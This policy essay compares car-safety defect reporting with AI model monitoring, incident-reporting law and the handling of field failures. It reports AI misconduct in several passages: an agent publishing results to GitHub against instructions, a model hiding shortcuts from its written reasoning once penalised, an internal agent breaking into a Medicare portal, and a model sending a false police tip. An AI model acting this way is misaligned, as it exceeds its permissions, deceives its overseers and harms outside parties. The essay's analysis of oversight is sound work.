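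For severe failures, such as giving a user workable instructions for a weapon, one confirmed case should be enough to act, without waiting for a statistically significant rise. A severity scale like Sheahan's can make this rule definite. For example, a developer might suspend a feature after a single confirmed case rated 6 or 7, but merely investigate when a fault rated 1 or 2 becomes twice as common. Road regulators don't always wait for evidence of a higher failure rate either. NHTSA investigated the Hondas on the basis of complaints alone.

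The planned response to an alarm also has to be feasible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore causes fairly little disruption, so OpenAI could begin with a cautious monitor and reduce unnecessary interruptions later. Switching off a whole system is harder. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff who rely on a model may lose the skill to work without it, and they recommend regularly practising important tasks without AI. They also advise hospitals to name in advance who must find the cause of a decline in performance.

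### Privacy

The SHRP 2 team had to discard about a million trips for lack of consent, and conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than a drive. Sheahan used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it, and therefore could not see how everyone else used ChatGPT.

Removing names is not enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the time and details of an agent's actions could identify its user, and that software for finding personal data mostly missed the sensitive content in sexually explicit stories. But if a developer deletes every revealing detail, it may also lose the evidence of what went wrong.

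In Anthropic's monitoring tool, Clio, Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar ones, and analysts see a description of each group instead of the conversations themselves. Clio leaves out groups with too few people, since a description of three people's conversations could reveal who they were. Its developers describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" and acknowledge that the tool cannot determine for certain what a user intended.

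Grouping similar conversations works well for learning what people use a chatbot for, and it could reveal a common failure that nobody thought to test for. It works less well for rare failures, because a behaviour that occurs 20 times in a million turns might form a group too small to show or disappear into a larger group of ordinary requests. To find rare failures, a developer can run graders inside its own protected systems, release only the counts to most of its staff, and let a few trained reviewers read the flagged passages. This exposes far fewer conversations than reading at random, but the developer still needs some random reading to find out what the graders miss. Learning more about rare failures therefore reduces users' privacy somewhat, and users should know which choice a company has made.

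### Turning field cases into new tests

IIHS based its small overlap test on real crashes, and AI developers can turn failures into tests much faster. In 2026, OpenAI gave a few staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model did things that the company's release tests had not caught. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but it also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, because the benchmark's instructions said to.

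OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also found that the model was worse at retaining its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to do better. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. When it replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers rated everything the safeguards missed as low in severity.

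Replaying a case does not always reproduce the misbehaviour, partly because of chance and partly because engineers cannot perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. A single replay without the misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that the problem has been fixed, so each case needs several runs. OpenAI says that models that improved on the new tests also behaved more safely in use, but it gives no figures.

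Starting with limited access made all this less risky. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the same order for its models in general: sandboxes (closed-off computer environments) during research, then closely monitored use inside the company, then release. Staff are not typical users, though, so monitoring has to continue at each stage.

When testers write a new test, they should also include variations of the original case, or developers may fix only that case, like the carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side. For example, if an agent published results without permission, testers could change the website, the type of data and the wording of the instruction. They should keep some cases out of training, because a model trained on every test case may pass without improving on other cases.

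Training against the signal that a monitor relies on is more dangerous. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

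Something similar happened with the Tesla drivers who nudged the steering wheel to stop Autopilot's warnings. In both cases, the signal became less informative once there was a reward for controlling it.

A developer can still use what its monitors find to write new tests, repair the tools or instructions that led to the failure, and train the model on results it can check separately, such as whether the code works. But it should leave the monitored signal out of the reward. Sheahan's judges use a user's worsening mood only to decide which conversations to examine, and OpenAI does not train ChatGPT to prevent that change. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people in a good mood might learn to flatter them, and the monitor would have fewer unhappy conversations to find.

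## Who must report failures, and who can check

A developer may monitor its model well and still misread the results or keep them to itself. US vehicle law requires carmakers to report certain information and gives NHTSA, a regulator separate from the carmakers, the power to investigate and press for a recall. Action on a defect can still stall at the reporting, investigation or recall stage.

### From complaint to recall

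Anyone can complain to NHTSA about a car, but a complaint helps only if the staff notice a pattern. In 1998, an analyst at State Farm, a car insurer, told the agency about 21 cases of tread peeling off a type of Firestone tyre fitted to the Ford Explorer. NHTSA did not open an investigation until 2000. By then, Ford had begun replacing the tyres in Saudi Arabia and other countries, but it did not have to report those replacements in the United States. NHTSA eventually linked the tyres to 271 American deaths.

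Congress responded that year with the TREAD Act, which led to early warning reports. Every quarter, the larger manufacturers must tell NHTSA about deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints involving their products. They must also report safety recalls abroad. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* acknowledges that manufacturers need not report a death unless somebody has alleged a defect, and that the reports do not identify cars with automated driving.

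If NHTSA staff suspect a defect, they can open an investigation, demand the manufacturer's records and test the vehicles. A manufacturer that concludes that its product has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy. Most recalls begin this way, sometimes under pressure from an investigation. NHTSA can also order a recall, though the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.

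After a recall, the manufacturer reports how many vehicles it has repaired, but that figure doesn't measure whether the remedy worked. NHTSA can check this by opening a recall query, as it did with Waymo's school-bus update.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Quarterly reports are too slow for software that changes every few weeks. In 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order, which now requires 106 named companies to report crashes directly. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which provide partial automation. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

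NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |
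| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report for this alone |

The five days begin when the company learns of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. It must report even if it has not confirmed the facts, and correct the report later. A company that fails to report faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

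Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA extended this to five days because its staff often did not follow up for several days anyway, and because companies usually contacted the agency at once about the most noteworthy crashes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. It also plans to turn the order, which expires in April 2028, into a regulation.

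Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the decision to stop requiring reports of Level 2 crashes that end only with a tow. The reporting order has a larger gap, because it defines a crash as a physical impact. Waymo had five days to report that one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but the order did not require it to report that its cars illegally passed school buses in Austin without touching anyone. A robotaxi can also block an ambulance without hitting anything. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA saw a "clear pattern" of such interference by July.

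NHTSA declined to require reports of near-misses because of the extra work, and said it also uses complaints and news reports. That is reasonable for near-misses in general, which are hard to count consistently, but it is a weaker argument for not requiring a report when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, because that is easy to define and already illegal.

### The GM ignition switch

Early warning reports did not prevent one of the system's worst failures. In 2014, General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stopped the engine, cut the power steering and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

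Anton Valukas, a lawyer hired by GM, traced the history in a 2014 report to the company's board. In 2002, the engineer responsible for the switch approved it even though it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. Over the next few years, GM received reports that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn off the engine. Its engineers classed this as a customer convenience issue because the driver could still steer and brake. They did not realise that the airbags would fail too. In 2005, GM told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

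In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper linked a Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch to the failure of its airbags in a crash that had killed two teenagers. The trooper found that the ignition was in the "accessory" position and the front airbags had not inflated. The trooper's report, which GM and NHTSA both had, cited GM's advice to dealers and suggested that the switch had moved before the impact.

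GM began tracking Cobalt crashes with failed airbags the same year, but its investigators looked for a fault in the airbags. They later noticed that the failures seemed confined to older cars, which should have pointed to a part that had changed. In 2006, the switch's engineer had approved a harder-to-turn version without changing the part number, so the company's records showed the same part in old and new cars. In 2013, an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt compared switches from different years and found the difference.

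NHTSA also had several chances to find the defect. In 2007, one of its managers proposed an investigation, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM's field staff. A panel turned it down because the Cobalt's airbags did not seem to fail unusually often compared with those of similar cars. The agency looked at the data again in 2010 and reached the same conclusion. It later fined GM $35 million for reporting the defect late.

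Comparing the airbag failure rate with that of similar cars was a sensible check, but airbags fail to inflate for many reasons, and a combined rate can hide one dangerous cause. The trooper's account of a single crash was more useful here. To use it, someone had to read it alongside the advice to dealers and know that turning the key would disable the airbags. GM had all of this information, but in different departments.

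### What AI laws require

AI incident rules are much newer, and most cover only severe harm. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about incidents among the problems that affect every kind of AI monitoring. These are the main rules in Europe and the United States:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it, to December 2027 for most uses | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | National regulators |
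| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of the models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
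| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also describe any related patterns they have found through monitoring, which can include near-misses.

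The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents", including deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York's amended law closely follows California's.

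NHTSA's order has a much lower threshold. A company must report a crash in which an airbag inflates, whether or not its software was at fault, so the agency may see a pattern before anyone knows the cause. If GM had been required to report only crashes it had traced to the ignition switch, it would have had nothing to report for years.

The laws also differ in whether companies must look for failures. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how those systems perform throughout their use. The EU code has signatories monitor their models after release and give independent evaluators free access to them. SB 53 requires large developers to send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it lets members of the public report incidents. None of these rules requires incident reports to include the number of conversations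 or tasks the model handled.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, it had three major proposals before it in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies so the government would not have to rely only on what companies chose to report.

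### Two late disclosures

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents released in the Australian parliament, that the agent first tried and failed to get private data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

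The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, and the company told the government on 10 September:

19 June to 12 August: 54 days before OpenAI had recorded the breach

12 August to 10 September: 29 days before it told the government

A reporting deadline would have affected only the second period, because it usually runs from when a company learns of an incident. Counting from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's 72-hour deadline on 15 August. But nobody was hurt, so the breach would probably not have met either state's definition of a critical safety incident. Shortening the first 54 days would have required better monitoring of the agent while it worked.

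OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before it gave the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. An early warning would have let the government close the hole in its server, whatever the investigation found later. NHTSA's order avoids this kind of delay by requiring a first report before a company has verified the facts.

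OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff opened it about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. A reporting deadline for companies would not have shortened the delay. The government needed a staffed contact point and a rule about whom to tell next.

Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also set up a local taskforce on cyber risks from AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Australia's government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

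In the second case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026, according to Fortune and The Business Times. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more believable false tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and they would have needed to know its source quickly.

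In both cases, the outsiders had part of the evidence but did not recognise it. The Medicare portal's staff had not noticed the break-in, and the police had no reason to think that an AI model had written a piece of spam. Only the developers could match these events with their agents' records. The public learned of the events because the developers searched those records and disclosed what they found.

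Austin's school district had its own bus cameras, so it did not depend on Waymo in this way. The footage could not show why a car had moved off, but it gave NHTSA a reason to ask Waymo for more information. An equivalent for AI agents might be a signed label that identifies the developer to each website an agent visits. A website's owner could then trace a strange request to the developer without waiting for the developer to find it, though an agent that was breaking rules might also remove the label.

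### Cost, confidentiality and misleading counts

NHTSA estimates that companies will file 9,574 reports and updates a year under its order, at about two hours each and a total cost of about $2.4 million, or roughly $250 per report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, says this estimate is far too low because companies must also review crashes that turn out not to need a report. Between 2018 and 2022, manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims a year under the early warning rules.

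If reviewing each of those claims took an hour, at NHTSA's average labour cost of about $126 an hour, the reviews would add $2.3 million and nearly double the cost of the order. The total would still be about 30 cents for each of the 15.7 million model year 2025 vehicles sold in the United States. The true cost could be several times higher, because ambiguous cases may take much longer and Level 2 systems are spreading quickly, but the order would still not be expensive.

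The alliance is more convincing when it says that nobody has shown what safety benefit the spending brings. NHTSA replies that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, but it does not estimate how many crashes these prevented. For AI developers, most of the work is likely to be finding incidents, as OpenAI's review of billions of runs suggests. A developer that already monitors its agents would need little extra work to report what it found.

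Companies also worry about revealing secrets. NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but companies may ask it to withhold three items: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outside researchers often need these details most to work out the cause. AI developers have another reason for secrecy, because someone might learn from a detailed report how to carry out an attack. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

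Giving the regulator the full report and the public a shorter one is a reasonable compromise, but the public must then rely on the regulator's judgement. NHTSA had the trooper's report on the Cobalt for seven years before the recall. An outside engineer might have understood it sooner, so regulators should also let independent researchers see confidential reports under suitable restrictions.

The third objection is that raw counts mislead people. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies do not have to state how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. The alliance says that this makes the data less useful. NHTSA answers that the order is meant to give early warning of defects rather than to rank companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. That is a fair defence of collecting the reports, but NHTSA also publishes them,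 and people will compare companies despite the warnings. Robotaxi operators already know their mileage, so reporting it each month would take very little effort.

Comparing crashes per mile would not correct for differences in how many crashes companies learn about. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One receives data from its cars automatically and learns of 95, while the other relies on owners and learns of 30. The first would appear about three times as dangerous. An AI developer that searches billions of runs will also find more incidents than one that waits for complaints.

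A company that must report only the failures it knows about has a reason not to look for more. NHTSA's order does not remove that incentive, because a company that has filed a report need not gather more details. A duty to monitor, like the EU's, makes it harder for a company to use ignorance as an excuse. Regulators could go further by testing each company's monitoring with planted incidents and publishing the share it catches. A high number of reported failures would then look less bad if the company had caught nearly all the planted incidents.
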